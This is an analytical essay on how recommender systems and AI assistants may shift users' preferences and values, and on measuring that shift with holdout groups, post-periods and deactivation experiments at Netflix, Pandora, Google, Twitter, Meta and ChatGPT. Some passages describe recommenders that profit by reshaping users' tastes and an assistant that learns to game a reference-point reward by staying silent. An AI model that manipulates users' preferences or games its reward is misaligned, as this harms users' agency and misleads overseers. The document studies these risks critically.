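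A neural network then learns to estimate a user's preferences from the history of lists and choices. Researchers can't observe the true preferences, so training scores each estimate by how well the choice rule predicts the user's next choice from it. They can then use the trained network to simulate how users would respond to a recommender that hasn't been deployed. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, the choice rule produces a choice, and the program adds that choice to the history. Many such runs give a forecast of how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.

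The ideal baseline would be a user who could see and take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. No such user exists, so the 2022 study instead uses a recommender that shows random items. This removes the influence of the recommender's objective, but "natural" is an odd description of a stream of random videos.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because only there could they check its guesses against the truth. They had 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them for training. They also built the simulation so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. They compared a recommender that maximised long-term engagement with one that also earned credit when its choices scored well by users' initial and natural preferences. These are the total scores, calculated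 from the simulated users' true preferences:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement plus both reference points | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender's users were highly engaged with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The second did much better on both reference points, as expected given that it was trained to, but its engagement score was about 30% lower. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree.

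The learned model ranked the recommenders in the right order overall, but it estimated the engagement-only recommender's score under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on that estimate would have believed the recommender was giving people things they would have liked anyway.

A real holdout would have exposed that error. The model has to extrapolate from the recommenders in its training data to a new one, and the researchers hope that real logs cover enough different recommenders to make this work. People in a holdout live under the baseline, so nobody has to extrapolate. With clicks alone, the company would still need the assumed choice rule. If it also surveys people in the holdout, it depends less on that rule, although survey answers have their own faults. The company still has to choose the baseline, and it gets the holdout's results only after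 the product has reached everybody else. A model can provide a forecast before launch, so a company would do well to have both and use the holdout to correct the model.

### When people change for good reasons

All these methods treat distance from a reference point as a warning sign, but people sometimes change because they have learned something. Suppose a manager's January answers show that he marks down applicants with foreign names. His assistant points this out, he is ashamed, and by December he has stopped. The record shows that his preferences have changed a lot, and comparison with the holdout population shows that the assistant caused the change. A system rewarded for keeping him close to his January answers or to the holdout population would have left his bias in place.

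This seems to me the most serious objection to using reference points, and the researchers who work on them largely accept it. The 2022 study warns against systems that try to keep preferences static. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is suited to limiting manipulation but is insufficient where people's existing preferences encode harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, they say, intervention may be needed to protect people's agency.

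Carroll and colleagues show that the difficulty is worse than it looks, using the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or do nothing. Once she has exercised, she feels energised and wants to be nudged, even on future occasions when she will be tired and won't want it. Her ratings and how they change are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would be glad of the trainer and appalled by the conspiracy feed. If they are right about both, no formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can give the right answer in both cases, because it must treat the two cases alike.

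A larger holdout or a more detailed record would measure Bob's and Diana's ratings more precisely, but the ratings would still match.

Carroll and colleagues' own answer to this is to allow influence only when every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction, and then, among the policies that pass this test, to choose one that no other improves on. Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. It would do so for Bob, Derek and Diana, though not for Taylor, and also for the manager if his January self objected to being corrected.

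Information about how a change came about looks more promising. One of Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraints forbids a system from increasing the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This separates the two cases that the ratings can't, because the conspiracy feed gives Bob false beliefs, while the nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything. But the constraint doesn't stop a system from changing people's minds with carefully selected true facts. Kanwal and Tran also exclude moral disagreement from the constraint, which is where the hardest cases are.

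Another of their constraints requires that people endorse what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end. On its own, this would allow Bob's conversion, because Bob is delighted with it once he is a believer. Kanwal and Tran combine it with their limits on the size and speed of influence. Those limits would restrain the conspiracy feed, but they could also rule out the manager's change of mind if it happened in one afternoon.

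Some apparent changes in preference are inconsistent answers rather than learning or damage. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six cases, each shown twice. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people had taken part at the start, so these figures describe the minority who kept coming back and passed the attention checks.

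Instability of this size can make a record look out of date when it isn't. Suppose someone has settled values but picks patient A only 90% of the time, because of tiredness or inattention. Two answers from that person will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. An analyst comparing one answer from January with one from December would see what looks like a change of mind in almost one in five such people. Asking each question twice on the same day, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps estimate how much disagreement to expect when nobody's values have changed.

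Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to simplify their decisions over time by using fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others' answers varied more or less at random. They think that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they say that choices alone don't show how or why a person changed. A preference record would be more useful if it stored people's reasons along with their answers. If the manager had written in January that foreign applicants never stay long, and the assistant had then shown him figures proving otherwise, a reader could see what had changed his mind.

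### Evidence or target

A reference point can be evidence without being a target, which partly answers the objection. People can use it to find out what changed and why, and then decide whether they mind. It becomes a target when the system earns reward for keeping people close to it, or loses reward as they move away. The 2022 study includes both uses. Its distance measure can flag a recommender for investigation, which uses the baseline as evidence, but adding the measure to the recommender's training objective makes the baseline a target.

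Whether the reference point is used as a target or as evidence matters most when a change is good. If the January record is a target, the assistant should leave the manager's prejudice alone. If it is evidence, it shows that he used to mark people down, and the holdout shows that the assistant changed him. The company might well advertise that finding, whereas the same finding about Bob would be a scandal. People don't need a formula to tell the two cases apart, because they can look at the content, reasons and facts in each. Using the reference point as evidence also gives the assistant less reason to game it, at least as long as nobody feeds the results of the investigation back into its reward.

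The reply has limits, because someone still has to decide which changes were for the better, and by then the system may have influenced that person too. A board of believers would find nothing wrong with what happened to Bob, even after seeing in the record that he once felt differently. Earlier values also aren't trustworthy merely because they predate the AI system. The manager's prejudice came from somewhere, and a record made before the assistant arrived still reflects whatever had influenced him by then.

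Incentives can also turn evidence back into a target. If every large departure from the baseline triggers an expensive inquiry, developers will build systems that avoid large departures, and the manager's assistant will learn to keep quiet. A company could reduce this pressure by also investigating products whose users change less than the holdout does, since lock-in shows up as too little change.

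The assistant has to act before any inquiry is over. When Alice asks for a burger in December, whether it orders the burger or the salad, it will be following either her current preference or an earlier one. It could use the record as evidence by telling her what she asked for in January, then leave the decision to her. But a reminder is also a form of influence, and the company would have to decide how often to repeat it.

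## Long-running holdouts on online platforms

Large online platforms already withhold parts of their products from random groups of users, sometimes for years, to check their own work. The basic tool is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

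A company can't work out the combined effect of all these changes by adding up the results of short tests, because some effects fade, others grow, and changes can interfere with one another. A holdout measures the combined effect directly. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a group of Facebook users who receive none of the changes under test, so that the company can measure the changes' cumulative effect over the longer term.

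### How a holdout works

The company begins by assigning accounts to groups at random. Twitter did this in June 2016 for existing accounts, then assigned each new account when its owner opened it. Analysts can check the assignment by giving both groups the same product for a while and confirming that they behave alike.

The company then withholds something from the holdout, such as a new feature or every update after a certain date, while the comparison group gets the current product. Each account has to stay in its group, because a person who switches has experienced both versions. After some months, analysts compare the groups. The company can then release the holdout by giving its members the current product, or continue the test. Netflix runs such tests periodically on a small fraction of its members, whereas Twitter's assignment lasted for the life of the account.

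A holdout measures the effect of whatever the company withholds. If the company withholds one feature, the comparison estimates the effect of that feature with the rest of the product in place. If it withholds every update for two months, the comparison estimates the combined effect of those updates but can't separate the effect of each one. Withholding the entire product would show what people are like without it, but this is practical mainly at launch. The company that makes Alice's assistant could do it then. Netflix could hardly refuse service to a random tenth of its subscribers, and researchers who want a comparison with no platform at all usually have to pay existing users to leave.

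### Two months of updates at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a bundled holdout covering 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender system as it stood before the test. The treatment group received each update as Netflix released it. The updates were routine engineering, such as retraining the ranking models and changing how much weight they gave to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings.

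The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. People also watched 1.2% more distinct titles. Recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted the same way. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, also looked for signs that people liked what they watched. Users gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of their plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. This is probably because better recommendations led people to start some titles they would otherwise have skipped, and people tend to like such titles less. After allowing for this, the researchers couldn't tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches.

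The paper's model explains the results by assuming that each person's tastes are fixed and that the updated system is better at identifying them. That is plausible over 60 days. But the viewing figures could be the same if the system had led people to like moderately popular titles, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The control group was also subject to influence, since its members still used a recommender and many had presumably used earlier versions for years. The inaction baseline in this experiment is therefore Netflix as it was in early 2025.

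### Effects that keep growing

Sixty days may also be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, varied the number of advertisements that listeners heard. According to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE, 2019), Pandora randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. The most heavily treated group heard more than twice as many advertisements as the least heavily treated. Listeners proved three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long test would have suggested. Sigerson and colleagues add that the effects after one year could be more than double those at two months.

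A single change can affect some outcomes more slowly than others. In another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Nobody knows how long an effect on people's values would take, so a holdout that shows no change after a few weeks is little evidence that their values will stay the same.

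Participants in the workshop gave a rough figure for social media. When a platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of people who use it each day takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the growth is exponential, the share of the final effect visible after t months is

1 − 2^(−t).

A one-week test would then show about 15% of the final effect, a two-month test 75% and a six-month test 98%.

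Some effects even change direction. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and similar content | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
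| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

Facebook's clickbait result resembles the earlier example of the disillusioned user. A system trained on data from the first month would infer that people wanted more clickbait. The later fall in activity is evidence against that inference, although it shows only that people used Facebook less, not why.

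Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 tests analyzed at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop tests with very large effects early and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, so the long experiments that exist are an unusual sample.

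Pandora's researchers used their experiment to check several methods of estimating long-term effects from a platform's ordinary logs, without the wait for a long experiment. Compared with the randomised result, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Carroll and colleagues to estimate natural preferences from logs, although their method is different and the researchers did not test it.

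### A changed user or a changed product

Suppose Alice orders more burgers than a customer in the holdout. She may want burgers more than she used to, or the assistant may put them at the top of the menu. An ordinary A/B comparison does not separate these explanations. Methods for separating them go back to Google's search-advertising group, which wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the group's approach.

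Write Y(x, y) for the average behaviour of people who see version x today and have seen version y until now. The ordinary comparison between versions A and B is then

Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)].

The first bracket is the effect of today's product on people with the same past. The second is the effect of past exposure to B, so any change in the users would appear there. Hohnhold and colleagues changed the experiment because they found it basically impossible to estimate the second effect by statistical modelling. That effect is often small, and the immediate effect varies with the season and other changes to the system.

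One solution is a "post-period", in which Google gives everybody version A after several months of the experiment. Both groups now see the same product, so any remaining difference, Y(A, B) − Y(A, A), must come from the different versions they saw before. But Google can measure this difference only after the treatment has ended.

The other solution gives results during the experiment. Google takes a large pool of users who normally see A and, every day, draws a new random group from it to see B for that day. It compares these people with a fixed group that has seen B all along. Both see B today, but only the fixed group is used to it, so the difference is Y(B, B) − Y(B, A). (The "users" are really browser cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser.)

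Suppose that version B shows more advertisements and that the number of clicks per 100 searches is as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Has seen A until now | Has seen B until now |
|---|---|---|
| Sees A today | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Sees B today | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The ordinary comparison gives 11 − 10 = 1 extra click, which makes B look like a success. That result combines a gain of 2 clicks from people who are new to B with a loss of 1 because people who have used B for a while are less willing to click. This change in users also shows up in the post-period, as a loss of 0.8.

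Hohnhold and colleagues found that after ten real changes to Google's advertising system, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly along exponential curves. Strong long-term effects on smartphones led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

The company behind Alice's assistant could use the same design. After a year, it could have all its customers, including the holdout, order from the same plain menu for a week. If the two groups ordered differently, that would show that a year with the assistant had changed the customers themselves, but not that it had changed their values. Someone who stops clicking on advertisements may have learned that most of them are useless and still want the same things as before.

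### When the recommender remembers

A post-period works only if both groups get the same product. That is hard to arrange on a personalised platform, because the system has learned from what each person did during the experiment. Switching everyone back to the standard version doesn't erase what it has learned.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for a week in spring 2022 to persuade people to go to bed. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos reminding viewers that it was late. For a random 10% of users, the recommender raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the person's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

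About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign backfired, raising use between 1 and 5 a.m. by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% in the treatment group as a whole. The platform then stopped boosting the videos, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders acted as an accidental experiment by the recommender on its users. Before the campaign, the recommender had rarely shown some people celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. The campaign showed them a celebrity, and their responses became training data that changed what the system recommended. In the treatment group, categories such as games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the feed during the campaign and over the following eight weeks. The increases tended to be larger for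 categories that had previously appeared alongside celebrity content.

The researchers inferred this process from the feeds and did not observe the recommender's internal updates. People became somewhat more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. The researchers considered whether the videos had instead worked as advertisements for celebrity content, but that should have made people especially likely to watch related videos when the system offered them. Luo and colleagues concede that the campaign may also have made people fonder of the platform in general, although live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not target, didn't increase.

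Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, night-time use rose by an estimated 93%, a surprisingly large effect from what was usually a single clip of under thirty seconds. It would be sensible to wait for a replication before relying on that number. Such effects also don't always last. In an experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that the effects of personalised podcast recommendations shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared.

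If the explanation is right, though, a brief intervention can unintentionally alter later evidence about a person. The platform could have measured how much the users themselves had changed by giving both groups, for one day, a feed that ignored their histories. Without such a test, the later difference between the groups combines any change in the people with a change in what the system showed them.

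### Four years without a ranked timeline

Twitter's holdout comes closest to the group the theory calls for. In 2016 the company began using machine learning to choose and order the posts on each user's home timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) explains that Twitter excluded a random 1% of accounts worldwide from this change. Those accounts continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, with the newest first. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Another 4% of accounts, which had the ranked timeline, served as the treatment group.

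Members of Twitter's control group had never had a ranked home timeline, whereas members of Netflix's control group had stopped receiving updates. Twitter also assigned new accounts at random, so the holdout continued to include newcomers as the platform grew.

Huszár and colleagues used it to measure which politicians the ranking favoured. They counted a person as reached if at least half of a post was visible on the screen for half a second, and defined

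amplification = (share of treatment group reached) / (share of control group reached) − 1.

If a party's posts reach 2% of the control group and 3% of the treatment group, their amplification is 50%. The researchers applied this measure to posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada, for instance, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not significant. When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can hold because politicians in the same party may reach overlapping audiences.

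Nobody outside the company could have produced these figures from the ranked timeline alone, because they depend on knowing what people would have seen without it. The comparison is limited because members of the control group still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, and saw posts shared by people with ranked timelines. Huszár and colleagues expect this exposure to personalisation to make the measured differences too small. The ranked timeline also changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment's own results.

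Twitter kept the control group's data out of the training of its ranking models, though it routinely tested the models' predictions on those users. This separation is useful for measuring the effects of ranking, but it meant that the models learned only from people who could have the ranked timeline. A system meant to learn what people wanted before ranking influenced them would most need data from the control group, whose behaviour the ranked timeline had not directly shaped.

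### What the holdouts leave out

The Twitter study measured what appeared on people's screens, not whether four years of ranking had changed their political opinions or what they wanted from a timeline. The other experiments recorded clicks, listening, viewing and subscriptions. Netflix's thumbs ratings are the closest any of them came to recording a judgement, but they concern individual titles, not whether the person is glad to spend the evening watching Netflix. Luo and colleagues say the sleep campaign's effect on users' welfare remains an open question. These holdouts show that companies can keep large random groups separate for years, but they provide little direct evidence about values.

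Members of these holdouts also remain users of the platform. Someone with a chronological timeline still uses Twitter, and someone with last winter's recommender still uses Netflix. If using the platform itself has changed what people want, it will have changed both the holdout and other users, so comparing the two groups may not reveal the change.

The missing questions would be fairly easy to add. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

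n ≈ 16 (σ / d)²,

where d is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Platforms need enormous groups because they look for tiny effects. If the standard deviation of viewing days is 60% of the average (an assumption for illustration), detecting Netflix's 0.21% increase takes about 1.3 million people in each group. In the home-cooking example, the assistant lowered ratings by 3 points on a scale of 0 to 10. With a standard deviation of 2.5, about a dozen people in each group would be enough to detect that, and 10,000 would be enough to detect a change of 0.1.

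Twitter could have found 10,000 people by surveying about one in 200 of the control accounts active each day. The replies would have represented only people who still used Twitter and were willing to answer.

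## Experiments that take social media or AI assistants away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a randomly chosen group of existing users to leave a platform for a while. This allows a comparison with people who don't use the platform at all, which Twitter's holdout couldn't provide. Such an experiment can begin after a technology has reached everybody, when it is too late for a holdout. But everyone who takes part has already used the technology, often for years.

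### Paying people to leave

Later experiments followed the pattern of the one that Kanwal and Tran summarise, which was run before the 2018 American midterm elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had randomly chosen Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the vote. Advertisements for the study reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 completed a first survey and entered the draw. Besides the changes in news consumption, polarisation and well-being already described, those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their views on political issues became less partisan by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Their feelings about the two parties changed by 0.06 standard deviations, too little to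 distinguish from chance.

The result closest to a measure of values is that people put a lower money value on Facebook after four weeks away from it, and they continued to use it less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of measuring what consumers gain from a product may overstate that gain. A system that learned Facebook's worth from what people would pay for it, or accept to give it up, would have arrived at a lower value in November than in October. The November value is arguably better informed, since these people had recently lived both with and without Facebook, but it doesn't show how someone who never joined would value it.

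Later experiments follow similar steps. Researchers recruit regular users and ask whether they would stop using the service for a stated sum of money. They survey those who agree, then randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group stays away for weeks and the control group for only a few days. Everyone then answers the same questions, and researchers often run another survey some time after the treatment group has returned.

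The controls also leave for a short time, so that the groups differ only in how long they stay away and how much they earn. If the controls never left, only the treated group would see themselves as part of a study about quitting, and they might report the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Controls with nothing to do might also drop out at a different rate, and closing an account could itself have effects.

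Comparing a six-week deactivation with a one-week control estimates the effect of the additional five weeks, so it misses anything that a short absence is enough to cause. If one day without an assistant reminded people that they like asking their friends for advice, and they kept doing so, both groups would change in the same way and the experiment would show no effect.

### Six weeks before an election

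The largest study of this kind took place before the 2020 presidential election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Meta paid for the study and its employees worked on it, but academic researchers had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

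The main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27%, the treated group, could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before election day. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week. Before the experiment, about 90% of participants used their platform on a given day. In the five weeks when only the treated group was being paid to stay off, 15% to 20% of that group used it on a given day. The estimates below allow for these lapses.

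The table gives the effects of deactivation. Most are in standard deviations, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Affective polarisation (feelings about the two parties) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
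| Issue polarisation (opinions on eight issues) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Turnout | Within about 1.6 percentage points | Within about 1.6 percentage points |
| Net vote for Trump (scale from −1 to 1) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | −0.012 to 0.034 |

Only the declines in participation met the researchers' preset significance threshold, which adjusts for the number of outcomes tested. People who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as before, according to both their own reports and official voting records.

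The small effect of leaving Facebook on knowledge combines two larger effects that partly cancel. People became worse at telling recent news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. But they may have become better at recognising misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, though this was not significant after adjustment. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

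The vote scale counts a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. Switching from Trump to Biden lowers a person's score by 2, so a fall of 0.026 in the average is equivalent to 13 people in a thousand switching. A shift of that size could matter in a close election, but the result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. Allcott and colleagues also point out that the effects on closely related measures, such as how favourably people viewed Trump, were too small to be easily consistent with it.

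About 20% of the control group reported a different vote in November from the one they had intended in September. An analyst with only the September record for comparison would have seen many such changes among the people who left Facebook, and could easily have attributed them to leaving. The control group shows that these changes were common anyway.

The timing of the answers also affected the results. Deactivation at first seemed to raise Republicans' belief in the legitimacy of the election. But the treated group tended to reply earlier, and Republicans' belief fell sharply during the two weeks in which replies came in. The apparent effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the date of each reply. A record of values needs an exact date for the same reason.

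Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the well-being results separately in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The surveys asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was not significant after adjustment for the other outcomes. Either effect would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect was 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

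Phone-tracking data from some of the participants show that leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day of app use, about three-quarters of which went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The comparison group without Instagram therefore spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other apps. If most social media shape people's wants in similar ways, removing one platform for a few weeks would reveal little of their shared influence.

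### What a result near zero rules out

"No significant effect" can mean that a study was too small to detect one. In seven earlier experiments on giving up social media, the average confidence interval for well-being was 0.28 standard deviations wide, so any one of them could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. The election study's intervals for attitudes are far narrower, and its interval for issue polarisation rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. This is evidence against the view that people's partisan opinions depend heavily on what they saw on Facebook in the previous month.

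The result doesn't rule out a large influence that takes a long time to wear off. Suppose that years of Facebook have shifted an attitude by e standard deviations, and that the shift halves every h weeks once a person leaves. After t weeks away, the change that an experiment can detect is

e × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

Suppose e is 0.5, a large effect by the standards of this research, and t is 5 weeks. If the half-life is five weeks, the attitude moves back by 0.25, which the study would have detected. If the half-life is a year, it moves back by only 0.03, which lies inside the interval. The study would have missed even this large effect if the half-life were longer than about 42 weeks. Allcott and colleagues similarly conclude that any contribution of Facebook to polarisation is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

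Small effects can also be hard to judge without knowing how fast attitudes change. Affective polarisation in America has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The estimated reduction of 0.031 from leaving Facebook, if it is real, would undo about a year and a half of that growth in five weeks. That reduction is tiny compared with four decades of growth, and the experiment can't show whether a longer absence would increase it.

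An average effect of zero may also combine opposite changes. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarisation among strong Democrats, while the estimate for strong Republicans was a non-significant decrease. The researchers suggest that both groups' opinions may have moved towards the Democratic position. This would move Democrats further from Republicans and Republicans closer to Democrats, so an index of polarisation could stay the same while opinions on the issues changed. To learn what people want, it would be better to report the answers to each question as well as the distance between the parties.

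These findings concern individuals who left Facebook while nearly everyone they knew stayed. They don't show what would happen if a whole country gave it up, since newspapers and campaigns would also behave differently. They also don't cover people who declined the invitation, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed the experiment. The sample was more liberal and more interested in politics than Facebook's users as a whole. Weighting the answers corrects for characteristics the researchers could observe, but may not correct for others, such as how attached people are to their accounts.

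### Two weeks without ChatGPT

A Stanford-led team has since applied the design to AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The team randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI services and read each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes conversations held on a phone. Someone who used a different assistant on a phone could go undetected unless they reported it in a survey.

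About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Treated participants also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. The researchers found no significant change in emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

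Written responses from the treated group suggest a reason. In 7.7% of them, people described turning to others when they would normally have asked an assistant, such as by asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues. In 18.8%, people described seeking more contact in general, but 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

Two weeks after the experiment, when people were free to use AI again, 442 of them answered another survey. The difference in loneliness remained at 0.16 standard deviations. The treated group also reported stronger feelings of competence and autonomy, neither of which had differed significantly at the end of the experiment. They said they were using AI much less than the control group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference in use was not statistically significant. That smaller sample may have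 been too small to detect a real change, or people may have overestimated how much they had cut down.

The effect is small enough that the study's weaknesses matter. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, and the effect they found was a third as large. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but studies that only just detect a small effect tend to overestimate it. The study also relied on self-reports from people who knew which group they were in.

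Attrition was also unequal, with about 86% of the treated group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the controls. Money is a likely reason, since treated participants could earn $80 for staying away, while controls could earn less than $6.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose that the longer assignment kept some people in the study who would otherwise have left, and drove nobody out. The control group would then need the 74.3% who finished plus another 11.6% who went missing to match the treated finishers. The missing people would make up 13.5% of the corrected group (11.6 / 85.9). If their loneliness changed by d standard deviations more than the other controls' did, the control average would be wrong by 0.135d. To produce the whole effect of 0.10, d would have to be about 0.74, which would mean the missing controls became much less lonely than the ones who stayed.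 That seems unlikely, but a d below 0.1 would be enough to push the result past the usual threshold for significance. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted the data to allow for attrition, which is reassuring to the extent that the people who left resembled others in ways the baseline survey measured.

Compliance was better than one might expect. Of the 263 treated participants who finished, 214 (81%) avoided AI for the full two weeks, as far as the researchers could tell, and 92% of the control participants who finished avoided it for their single day. Counting dropouts, about 70% of the people assigned to two weeks finished the study and avoided AI throughout.

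The participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find these 625. Anyone whose job depended on an assistant, or who couldn't face two weeks without one, had good reason to refuse. If AI changes some people's values more than others', those who depend on it most may well be among the most changed, and this sample would contain few of them.

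The experiment mainly measured well-being and social behaviour rather than values. A person can become less lonely without wanting anything different from life. Even the survey's questions about autonomy concern whether people feel in control of what they do, not how much they care about being in control. No randomised experiment seems to have withdrawn AI assistants and measured people's attitudes or values yet. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) covers the withdrawal of language models, but it is a diary study of how knowledge workers experienced it.

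Adding the questions would have taken little extra work. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Netflix, a study needs about 180 people in each group to detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 1,600 to detect one of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues had enough people to detect a large change in values but not a subtle one. Two weeks is also a short time for values to change, so a null result would have raised the same doubts as the null results on polarisation.

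### Stopping is not the same as never starting

To find out what Alice's assistant has done to its users' values, one would compare them with people who never had it. A deactivation experiment compares them with people who had it and gave it up. In the notation for Google's experiments, let B mean having the assistant and A mean not having it, so that Y(A, B) is the average answer of former users. Then

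Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)] + [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)].

A deactivation experiment measures the part of an assistant's influence that disappears when people stop using it. Deactivation alone can't measure the influence that remains, because everyone in the experiment has used the assistant before.

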